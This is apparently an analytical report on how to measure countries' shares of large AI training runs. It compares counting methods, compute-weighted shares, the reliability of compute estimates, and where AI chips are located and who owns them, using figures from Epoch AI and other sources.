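In practice, Stanford HAI's count seems to have been based on Google's nationality rather than on where its researchers work. Reading the papers would not necessarily fix this, because Google's technical reports on Gemini, its main family of models, list the author as "Gemini Team, Google" and do not identify which contributors work in London.

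Dividing Google's 12 models equally between the two countries would reduce the American total from 50 to about 44 and raise the British total from 1 to 6 or 7, still enough for third place.

### Recounting the 453 models

The same choice affects which country leads the count of large-scale models. Leaving the multinational class out, China has 169 models and the United States 151. If the United States receives a total credit of *u* from the 63 multinational models and China receives *c*, the American lead is:

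(151 + *u*) − (169 + *c*) = *u* − *c* − 18

The United States leads when its credit from the joint models exceeds China's by more than 18. Here are the results of several ways of distributing the 63:

| Treatment of the multinational models | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 kept separate | 151 | 169 | China by 18 |
| All 63 to the United States | 214 | 169 | United States by 45 |
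| Half of each to the United States, half to countries other than China | 182.5 | 169 | United States by 13.5 |
| Half of each to the United States, half to China | 182.5 | 200.5 | China by 18 |
| 33 counted in full for the United States, 30 kept separate | 184 | 169 | United States by 15 |
| Half of each of the 33 to the United States, 30 kept separate | 167.5 | 169 | China by 1.5 |

If China gets none of the class, the United States overtakes it with more than 18 of the 63, or 29 percent. If the two countries divide the whole class between them, the United States needs at least 41, leaving China at most 22, so the order changes at a split of roughly 64 to 36.

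Epoch AI's chart does not show how many of the 63 joint models involve a Chinese developer. If the 31 to 33 with a British developer are American–British, at most 32 can involve China, and the number may be far smaller. That number would not settle the ranking by itself, because a model developed jointly by an American and a Chinese organization adds one to both totals under whole counting, or half to both under equal fractional counting, and so leaves the gap unchanged.

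Which country leads depends on how many more of the joint models involve the United States without China than involve China without the United States. Under whole counting, the United States leads if that difference is more than 18. Under fractional counting, if two countries share each model equally, the difference has to be more than 36. For any difference from 19 to 35, whole counting puts the United States first and fractional counting puts China first.

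The 33 apparent American–British models fall within that range. Under whole counting, they put the United States 15 models ahead of China. China could take the lead only if, among the other 30 models, those involving China but not the United States outnumbered those involving the United States but not China by at least 16. That seems unlikely, given how many large American companies work with partners abroad. Under fractional counting, the 33 models leave the United States 1.5 behind, and it would need at least four more of the other 30 models to involve it without China than China without it. It is therefore unclear which country leads under fractional counting, especially since each count may be off by about one.

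The trend depends less on how multinational models are counted, because China gained on the United States in 2025 either way. If they are kept as a separate class, the lead switched between the two countries several times in 2024, and China stayed ahead from late January 2025 to the end of the data. If they are all assigned to the United States, China never led, but it reduced the American lead from 54 at the end of 2024 to 45 in September 2025.

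### Models built on another country's weights

A developer can also use foreign work without a foreign partner, by fine-tuning a model whose weights a company abroad has published. The developer usually releases the resulting model under its own name.

Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, grouped 46 models from the American chip company Nvidia's Nemotron family by the starting weights named in their public documentation. Of these, 27 began as Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, 10 used Nvidia's own weights, and 9 began as Llama models from Meta. All 46 are American if classified by publisher, but 27 (59 percent) are Chinese and 19 are American if classified by the origin of their starting weights.

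The researchers, from the technology company Cisco and the model-comparison company VAIL, then checked whether traces of this ancestry survived Nvidia's further training. VAIL's tool runs every model on the same text and computes a numerical fingerprint from the outputs, while Cisco's compares the models' weights directly. For each Nemotron model, the team took the 100 closest matches in VAIL's catalog of 1,159 models and the 15 closest in Cisco's catalog of 184, and calculated what share of them were Qwen models.

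| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of nearest models, by behavior | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 28.1% | 20.9% |
| Nvidia's own | 20.4% | 11.9% |
| Llama | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| *Qwen's share of the whole catalog* | *14.9%* | *12.0%* |

The order is the same with both tools, and according to the team's tests, chance would produce an order this clear only about once or twice in 100,000 tries. The evidence is weaker across all 37 Nemotron models in Cisco's catalog. Qwen models were 1.27 times as common among their nearest models as in the catalog generally, with a confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.56, so there may be no overall effect. Chang and colleagues also stress that models can resemble each other because of similar designs or training data, so the fingerprints agree with the documented ancestry but would not prove it without the documentation.

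The ten models that started from Nvidia's own weights resemble Qwen in behavior more than one would expect by chance, but not in their weights. Nvidia has documented using Qwen models to generate training text, which might explain the resemblance, although the study did not test this. Chang and colleagues count a model as a descendant of another only if its weights derive from the earlier model, whether through further training, a merger of several models' weights, or formal distillation, in which a developer trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Training on text generated by Qwen does not meet this definition, so the ten models remain American by descent, however much of that text they learned from.

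In counts of large training runs, one run can appear in two countries' totals. Epoch AI defines a model's training compute as the total for pretraining and fine-tuning. Suppose Alibaba uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train a Qwen model, and Nvidia then uses 3 × 10^22 FLOP to adapt it. By that definition, the Nvidia model's training compute is 3.03 × 10^24 FLOP, so it counts as a large-scale American model, even though Alibaba performed 99 percent of the computation and Nvidia's own part falls below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for large-scale models. The original Qwen model also counts for China.

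The database does not count base models consistently. Its training time excludes time spent on a previously published base model, so the record for the adapted model would combine both companies' compute with only Nvidia's training hours. Rahman and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their list of unconfirmed large models, but they did not describe doing the same for the confirmed ones.

It is reasonable to credit Nvidia with a separate model when counting products, but a count of large training runs should include Alibaba's pretraining once, for China, and Nvidia's adaptation only if it is large enough by itself. A count of runs would use the base-model field to find adapted models and compare only the new computation with the threshold.

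It is hard to say how much this would change China's lead of 169 to 151. There are 27 Nemotron models with Qwen weights, more than the gap of 18, but most of them may be too small or too recent to appear in the chart. Each one removed from the American total would widen China's lead by one, and each one moved to China's total would widen it by two. Treating Chinese models built on American weights the same way would narrow the lead. One such model is DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is Meta's Llama trained further on text from DeepSeek's R1 model.

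## Do the shares change when bigger runs count for more?

A plain count gives every model above its threshold the same weight, so a run of 10^26 FLOP counts the same as a run of 10^23 FLOP, despite using a thousand times as much compute. If runs are weighted by compute instead, a country's share is its developers' training FLOP divided by the total for all developers.

The two methods can give nearly opposite results. Suppose one country has a single run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and another has twenty runs of 10^24. The second country has 20 of the 21 models, or 95 percent, but its share of the compute is:

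(20 × 10^24) / (5 × 10^26 + 20 × 10^24) = 3.8 percent

A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took about that much compute, and calls it the largest known training run.

Weighting by compute also favors recent models. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). If each year's largest run is five times the size of the previous year's, the latest accounts for 80 percent of their combined compute. A cumulative weighted share therefore mostly describes the past year, while a cumulative count gives a model from 2021 as much weight as one from last month.

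### Shares at rising thresholds

Raising the compute threshold shows the effect of size without adding up uncertain compute figures. The table uses the September 2025 chart of models above 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and the later estimate for Grok 4. It assigns each model to the country where its developer is headquartered and keeps multinational models separate.

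| Runs included | Models | United States | China | Multinational | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 453 | 33% | 37% | 14% | 15% |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33 | 61% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Five largest | 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

China leads narrowly at the lowest threshold, but above 10^25 FLOP the United States has 20 models, five times as many as China. Eight of the American models came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic, two each from Meta, xAI and the start-up Inflection, and one from Nvidia. Of the four Chinese models, two came from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and one each from ByteDance and Huawei. All six multinational models came from Google DeepMind. The other three models came from Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

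The three runs above 10^26 FLOP are Grok 4, Grok-3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4's place is doubtful, because Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is in the upper part of a probable range that starts at 5 × 10^25. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth complete the top five, although Meta was still training Behemoth when Epoch AI compiled the list. Without Behemoth, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra would tie for fifth. The largest Chinese run, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, used an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fourteenth of Grok 4's compute.

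These figures are more than a year old, so the last three rows would not include a large Chinese run from late 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI calls Grok 4 the largest known run on a page that links to polling data from July 2026, but some of the page's text is older. It lists the size of the model database as 3,200, though the database passed 3,600 long ago.

The search for models above 10^25 FLOP was also more thorough for American companies. Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from six American developers and one Chinese developer, ByteDance, that were known to have enough chips. It checked other developers more briefly, and looked for Chinese models on two Chinese leaderboards. Epoch AI also used access to chips to judge whether models were above the threshold. Eight of the 33 have no compute figure, and Epoch AI included them partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the hardware for runs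 of that size. It put two strong Chinese video models, Kling and Seedance, on a separate list of 22 models that are probably below the threshold, partly because of the hardware their developers had. This reasoning is sensible for any single model, but it means that the American lead in large runs is partly inferred from the American lead in chips.

The United States' lead at 10^25 FLOP would survive most corrections. Without the eight models that have no figure, the United States has 16 of the remaining 25 models (64 percent) and China has 4 (16 percent). On the full list, China would overtake the United States only if the models on the doubtful list that turned out to be above the threshold included at least 17 more Chinese models than American ones.

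A threshold that rises over time gives a less lopsided result, because it includes the largest runs of earlier years. Malik's *70 Years of AI* analyzed 3,305 of Epoch AI's records and found that the United States had produced two-thirds of all frontier models, the United Kingdom 7 percent and China 4 percent. Those figures cover 1950 to 2025, so they include models that would be tiny today. Malik also kept only one country for each model, so a model developed jointly across countries counts for only one of them.

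China's small share of the largest training runs is consistent with slower compute growth in its top models. In January 2025, Epoch AI compared language models that ranked among China's ten largest when released with those that ranked among the ten largest elsewhere. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in the Chinese group and 4.8-fold in the other. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese developers would have needed about two years to reach the level others had already reached, which implies a roughly eightfold gap (2.9 × 2.9). The gap was widening by about 66 percent a year, or by 35 percent counting only the largest model in each group. Epoch AI warned that it might have missed more Chinese models than non-Chinese ones, but thought this unlikely to matter much for the largest models.

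### Shares of compute by year

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg weights national shares by training compute, using Epoch AI's data on notable models to August 2026. For each year, Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of all the models released and splits the total among the United States, China and the rest of the world. Compute for multinational models is divided equally among the countries involved. Poleg finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all the compute.

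A similar calculation is possible with the 25 models above 10^25 FLOP that have a numerical estimate. Together they took about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP. Sorted by year of release, and with Google DeepMind separate, the shares are:

| Year of release | Total FLOP | United States | China | Google DeepMind | France and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 51% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| 2024 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 58% | 23% | 5% | 14% |
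| 2025, to about midyear | 8.2 × 10^26 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| All three | 12.4 × 10^26 | 84% | 7% | 5% | 3% |

The shares change a great deal because so few runs determine them. Google DeepMind's 49 percent of 2023 compute comes entirely from Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Splitting that model equally between Britain and the United States would give Britain 24 percent of the year's compute. In 2025, Grok-3 accounts for more than half of the total. Adding Grok 4 to the 25 models would raise the overall American share to 89 percent. The two Grok models would then make up 55 percent of the world total, so the American share would depend largely on one company's spending.

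Google DeepMind's total for 2025 is zero only because its large models from that year have no numerical compute estimates. It released Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video model Veo 3, and Epoch AI thinks all three passed 10^25 FLOP. Poleg also includes only models with a numerical estimate, so a model without one counts as zero. This probably explains part of the finding that the United States and China hold nearly all the compute, since a rule that divides Google DeepMind's compute between two countries has no effect if that compute is missing. If Gemini 2.5 Pro alone took 10^26 FLOP, for example, Britain's half would be 5 percent of the 2025 total, more than four times China's share.

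The table also leaves out models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, the range where Chinese developers have their largest share of models. The chart of large-scale models includes about 420 of these, 165 of them Chinese and 131 American. If they averaged 10^24 FLOP each, including them would raise China's share of all compute from 7 to 15 percent and lower the American share from 84 to 71 percent. That average is a generous guess, and even so the smaller runs would account for only a quarter of the total.

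### Missing and uncertain estimates

Only 38 percent of Epoch AI's records have a compute estimate, but that figure is a poor measure of how much the gaps affect compute-weighted shares, because most of the models without estimates are probably small. A few missing frontier models can matter more than a thousand academic ones, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have become secretive about their frontier models. Stanford HAI therefore cautions that, although American models still appear to use more compute than Chinese ones, the comparison for recent years "cannot be fully substantiated".

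Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed compute from its test scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute it knows, reads off the compute that matches the model's score on each test, and takes the median. To check the method, it hid the true compute figures for known models and estimated them from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

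The method tends to overestimate the compute used by efficient developers, because it treats a good benchmark score as a sign of a large run. In the test, it also overestimated all three models from Chinese developers. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its true compute, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-72B was nearly double, which would have wrongly put it above 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for GLM-4-Plus, which accounts for 43 percent of the Chinese compute in the table above, is also based on benchmark scores, so it could be as inflated as any American figure.

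In December 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is direct evidence that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's runs. Kaplan attributes the low figures to fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong, so it cannot be leaving out a large second stage of training.

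Kaplan's statement is about "most" models, so a few could be much larger. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also covers only models from 2026, so it doesn't directly correct the 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4, though it makes a figure above 10^26 FLOP less plausible. If Opus 4 used less than that, every known run above 10^26 FLOP in the first table came from xAI.

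It would be a mistake to apply the same correction to every American company. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), although it cannot see their data. Developers generally keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Still, halving all the American estimates is a useful stress test. If a country's share of compute is *s*, halving its estimates and leaving everyone else's unchanged gives it a new share of:

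(*s*/2) / (*s*/2 + 1 − *s*) = *s* / (2 − *s*)

Applied to the 25 models, with Google DeepMind's estimates unchanged, this gives:

| Year of release | United States, as estimated | United States, halved | China, as estimated | China, after the halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 2024 | 58% | 41% | 23% | 32% |
| 2025, to about midyear | 99% | 97% | 1% | 3% |
| All three | 84% | 73% | 7% | 12% |

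By this formula, halving can lower a share by at most about 17 percentage points. The American share for 2024 falls by almost that much, because the effect is greatest for a country with a little under 60 percent of the total. For a country with nearly all the compute, even a large error hardly changes the share.

If the Chinese estimates are correct, the American ones would have to be about 12 times too high for the two countries to be level over the whole period. For 2024 alone, they would have to be only 2.5 times too high, which is close to the average error of the method based on test scores. The American lead for that year is therefore much less certain.

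The evidence also doesn't justify halving every American figure. Inflection itself reported the compute for Inflection-2, and Epoch AI rates its estimates for Llama 3.1-405B and both Grok models as high-precision. Halving only the American estimates that Epoch rates as less precise lowers the overall share from 84 to 81 percent. Halving only Anthropic's lowers it to 82 percent. Removing Grok-3 has a larger effect, lowering the share to 75 percent.

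The chip time needed per FLOP also varies. Developers can train with 16-bit numbers or with less precise 8-bit numbers, which an H100 chip processes about twice as fast. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute. After Anthropic's statement, he revised his guess to 16-bit arithmetic and about 25,000 H100s' worth, which is a quarter of the FLOP but half the hardware. These are one commenter's guesses, but they show that a country's share of FLOP could differ from its share of chip time even if every developer reported honestly.

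A model's compute figure leaves out some of the compute used to develop it. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now also use a lot of compute for distillation and for generating synthetic training text. Regulations often ignore this compute, and Epoch AI's database field excludes it too. A model trained on the outputs of a larger foreign model could therefore add little to its own country's compute-weighted share, while the compute used to teach it is counted abroad or not at all.

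The totals also leave out experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find a good training recipe before they commit to an expensive run. Denain and Wu's spending figures suggest that leaving out experiments understates the American share, because final runs made up a smaller part of research computing at OpenAI than at the two Chinese developers they studied. Three companies are too few to establish a national pattern, but this error would at least partly offset any overestimates of American final runs.

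### Breadth and concentration

Plain counts are useful for judging how widely the ability to train large models has spread. A country with twenty runs of 10^24 FLOP probably has more people who know how to organize such a run than a country with one giant run, and it is less exposed to the failure of a single company. Malik found that the American share of all models fell from roughly 60 percent in 2018 to 38 percent in 2024, a change that a compute-weighted total would largely hide.

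Counts are also less sensitive than weighted totals to errors in the compute estimates. If the estimate for Grok-3 were halved, the model would still count as one run above 10^26 FLOP, but the weighted American total would shrink by more than a fifth. Halving all the American estimates would push four models below 10^25 FLOP and lower the American share of models above that threshold from 61 to 55 percent, while the weighted share would fall by 11 points.

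Counts are least reliable for smaller runs. Epoch AI notes that as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, models just above it become less likely to be notable or publicly documented. A count of runs above 10^23 FLOP therefore measures the breadth of a country's AI training, but includes the range where records are least complete.

Weighted shares are better for questions about concentration, such as which country's developers use most of the computation that goes into released models, or how much of it a few companies use. They would also be the natural basis for estimating demand for chips and electricity, if the missing runs could be filled in. Counting Grok 4 and a model of 10^23 FLOP equally would be wrong for these purposes, since Grok 4 took about 5,000 times as much computation.

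Neither method measures capability, although people often use compute as a stand-in for it. GPT-4.5 has a weight of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the calculations above, while OpenAI's later model o3 has no weight because Epoch AI could not estimate its compute. Yet Radar Digital reports that o3 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability tests, 149 to 137.

Counting developers avoids some of the problems of both methods, because a company cannot raise its country's total by releasing more versions or by building a single enormous model. Twelve developers produced the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Six were American, three were Chinese, and the others were Google DeepMind, Mistral and Aramco. The United States therefore has 50 percent of the developers and China 25 percent, a much smaller American lead than in compute.

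## Where are the machines that do the training?

No one publishes a count of training runs by the country where they took place, and Epoch AI's list of model fields has none for a run's location. Anyone who wants national shares under the location rule has to infer them from where computing capacity is located.

A second dataset from Epoch AI lists large clusters of AI chips and gives each cluster's country, owner and users. Matching the models in the first dataset to these clusters would show where individual runs took place, but too many clusters are missing. The 2025 study that produced the cluster data covered only about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

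### Capacity by country

That study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI training and, when it began operating, had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and records of notable models, and found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025, plus 225 older ones. The national shares come from 470 systems, weighted by theoretical top speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

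In March 2025, the United States hosted about 75 percent of the measured performance (9.1 × 10^20 FLOP per second), China about 15 percent (1.9 × 10^20), and the European Union a little under 5 percent (5.6 × 10^19). Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which used to be prominent in public supercomputing, now have marginal shares.

China's share depends on the unit. The study also gives totals in H100-equivalents, which use a chip's faster 8-bit speed if it has one. By that measure, the United States has 850,000, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. China has 11 percent of the three combined, so its share of the world total must be lower. Switching from 16-bit speed to H100-equivalents raises the American figure by about 60 percent relative to the Chinese one, which suggests that many Chinese systems in the dataset use chips with no faster 8-bit mode.

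The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and it probably covers government systems better than corporate ones, because governments are more open about their projects. Pilz and colleagues warn that adding a single system could noticeably change the distribution, but they still consider the national shares fairly reliable because they could check them against other data. They are less sure about earlier years. China's share appears to have risen from about 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent at the start of 2022 before it fell, but the peak may be an artifact of the low coverage.

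Missing Chinese systems are the main worry. If the researchers had found Chinese systems only half as often as those elsewhere, China's true share would be:

(2 × 15) / (75 + 2 × 15 + 10) = 26 percent

The Federal Reserve (2026), which used later Epoch AI data for its charts, tells readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

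Newer data from a different kind of source do not indicate a large undercount. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates based on customs records and China's own chip production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The customs approach works because Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips (何 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so most of them leave a record when they are exported. The same article reports that the United States took 78 percent of the new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, which implies that its average chip is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

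Customs records show where a chip was shipped, but it may have moved on since or may still be in a warehouse. Two countries' records of the same trade can also disagree. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. An H200 has the same top speed as an H100, so counting these chips would greatly increase an estimate of China's compute, even though none of them were training anything.

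### Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia

According to the customs figures, the United States and China have about 82 percent of the compute added since 2022. Europe, the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Japan, India and the rest of the world have the other 18 percent. Epoch AI's published summary doesn't break down that 18 percent, so the evidence for particular regions is patchier.

The best figure for Europe is the 2025 study's measurement of 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union. Coverage was low, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that a country's real capacity was probably five to ten times the measured amount. That would give the European Union 250,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025, far less than the United States had on any reasonable adjustment.

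The available information on the Gulf is mostly about planned data centers and the number of computing clusters. Stanford HAI counted three state-backed AI clusters in the Middle East and North Africa in 2025, compared with 44 in Europe and Central Asia. Pilz and colleagues noted that the Saudi and Emirati governments were investing in domestic computing, but that most such national projects were small next to the leading American systems. The Emirates' share may grow through partnerships. OpenAI's Stargate data-center program extends to the United Arab Emirates, as well as the United Kingdom, Norway, India, South Korea and Argentina. Under the location rule, runs at those sites would count for the host countries, even though an American developer would direct them.

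According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia counted hardware equivalent to about 86,000 of its chips at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. That is more than the 2025 study found in the European Union, although the study missed most European capacity. A training run in one of Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers would count as Malaysian under the location rule and Singaporean under the ownership rule, whoever the customer was.

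### Why counting buildings doesn't help

The number of data centers in a country is a poor guide to how much training happens there. A frequently quoted count gives the United States 5,427, but most data centers store files and run websites and business software, and many contain no AI chips. Those with AI chips differ enormously in size, but each adds only one to the count. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, a major Chinese site, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee.

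AI computing is concentrated at a small number of sites. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 very large AI data centers, operating or under construction. Together they had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Three of the top 60 were in China.

Even a count restricted to AI clusters can be misleading. Stanford HAI's chart of state-backed clusters gives China 85 and North America 41, although North America leads on every measure of capacity. The chart leaves out privately owned clusters, and companies held about 80 percent of the measured performance in 2025. Most of the largest private systems are American, so the count omits most of the capacity that puts the United States ahead.

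### Who owns the machines

A machine's owner may be based in a different country from the machine. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) draws this distinction across the AI supply chain, which it divides into 137 elements. Swiss companies are linked to nine of these elements, but only one is on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one element linked to its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

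Epoch AI uses company accounts, capital spending and analysts' figures to estimate who owns AI chips. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 percent of the world's AI compute to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. A later Epoch AI calculation puts the five companies' share at 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American companies, and their share had been falling.

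The 71 percent owned by these five companies is close to the 72 percent located in the United States, but the two figures measure different things. The ownership figure includes the companies' machines abroad. Chips in a Microsoft data center in Ireland, for example, would count toward Ireland's share by location and the American share by ownership. The ownership figure also leaves out other American owners, such as the cloud company CoreWeave. xAI alone had roughly 3 percent, so the total American share by ownership was at least about 74 percent.

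The gap between the two Chinese figures is larger, at about 10 percent by location and just over 5 percent by ownership. Some of it may come from differences in methods and dates, since the customs estimate runs further into 2026. Foreign companies also own some machines in China, and the ownership estimate excludes all chips that entered China in violation of American export controls.

### Adding the smuggled chips

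Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

The estimate combines two calculations. One starts from indictments and press reports about chips that went missing outside China, and gives a median of about 530,000. The other starts from the market for such chips inside China, and gives about 700,000. Public allegations, most of them not yet proven in court, add up to nearly 300,000. How far the total exceeds that depends on the share of smuggling that went undetected, which Epoch AI can only guess at. A separate estimate by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, with a similarly wide range.

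The correction matters for China's share of ownership. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so just over 5 percent is roughly 1.1 million. The smuggled chips are presumably already in the world total, because their makers sold them to someone, so they only need to move from other owners to China. With the median estimate, China's share becomes:

(1.1 million + 0.66 million) / 20 million = 9 percent

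The ends of the interval give 7 and 14 percent. The corrected figure is close to the customs estimate of 10 percent by location, so smuggling could explain most of the gap between the two estimates if the customs records included many of these chips.

| Measure | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of measured supercomputers | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Location of compute, from customs and production data | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
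| Location of newly added compute only | first half of 2026 | 78% | not given |
| Ownership | end of 2025 | 71% for five companies, at least 74% in all | just over 5% |
| Ownership, with smuggled chips | end of 2025 | not recalculated | about 9% (7–14%) |

None of these figures includes computing capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### From capacity to training runs

It would be convenient to treat these shares as shares of training runs, but even the largest runs need only a small part of the world's capacity. Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, was the leading system in March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a top speed of 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10^23 FLOP, enough to qualify as large-scale, would take:

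10^23 / (0.40 × 1.98 × 10^20) = about 1,260 seconds, or 21 minutes

If Colossus had about 1 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, it would take 73 days to complete a run the size of Grok 4, the largest known. A country with 1 percent of capacity could therefore host the world's largest run if its machines were in one place and free for that long, and a country with ten times as much might host no large runs.

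Most AI computing capacity is used for work other than training large models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements users see. Some chips in the sales totals also weren't running yet. About 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

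Developers also use their own share to serve users and run experiments. OpenAI used an estimated 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. If the proportion was similar a year later, the final runs behind its released models would have used at most 1.4 percent of the world's compute, and less after subtracting the chips used to serve users. These figures are rough and come from different years, and spending is an imperfect proxy for FLOP. Still, most of a country's computing capacity is used for something other than large training runs.

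Ownership is an even weaker guide to who is training, because most frontier developers train on chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. OpenAI's capacity comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon, including about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a single Amazon campus in Indiana. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore estimates the compute developers use separately from the compute they or their parent companies own. Its first estimates cover only the largest American developers, so there is no matching figure for China or Europe.

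Tenants can also change quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. The data center stayed in Tennessee under the same owner, but a different company could now train its models there.

Developers have no strong economic reason to keep their training at home. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank paper, modeled trade in computing services among 85 countries. The cost of producing compute differed by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. Cheap electricity gives a country a limited advantage, which modest problems with regulation, financing or trust can cancel. On this model, developers would tend to rent where contracts are dependable and capacity is already available, which fits the American share by both location and ownership.

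### Runs at more than one site

Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0 across several AI supercomputers, and that OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5. They expect more developers to do this as it becomes harder to get enough electricity at one site. They extrapolate that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is about the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses.

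If all the sites are in one country, the location rule still assigns the whole run to that country. If they are in different countries, the natural solution is to divide the run in proportion to the computation done at each site. Suppose a developer does 3 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining in Norway and 1 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in Texas. Norway would get three-quarters of the run and the United States one-quarter. Whole counting would give each country one run, and a rule based on the main site would give the entire run to Norway. Only the developer, and perhaps its cloud companies, would know how the computation was split.

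Applying the threshold to each site separately can also lead to miscounted runs. In this example, each site's part reaches 10^25 FLOP, so one run could be counted as two. If a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP were split equally between the two sites, neither part would reach the threshold, even though the whole run would.

### Emirati and British models on American machines

Chinese developers are the best-known users of foreign data centers, but developers elsewhere have also trained abroad or on foreign-owned machines.

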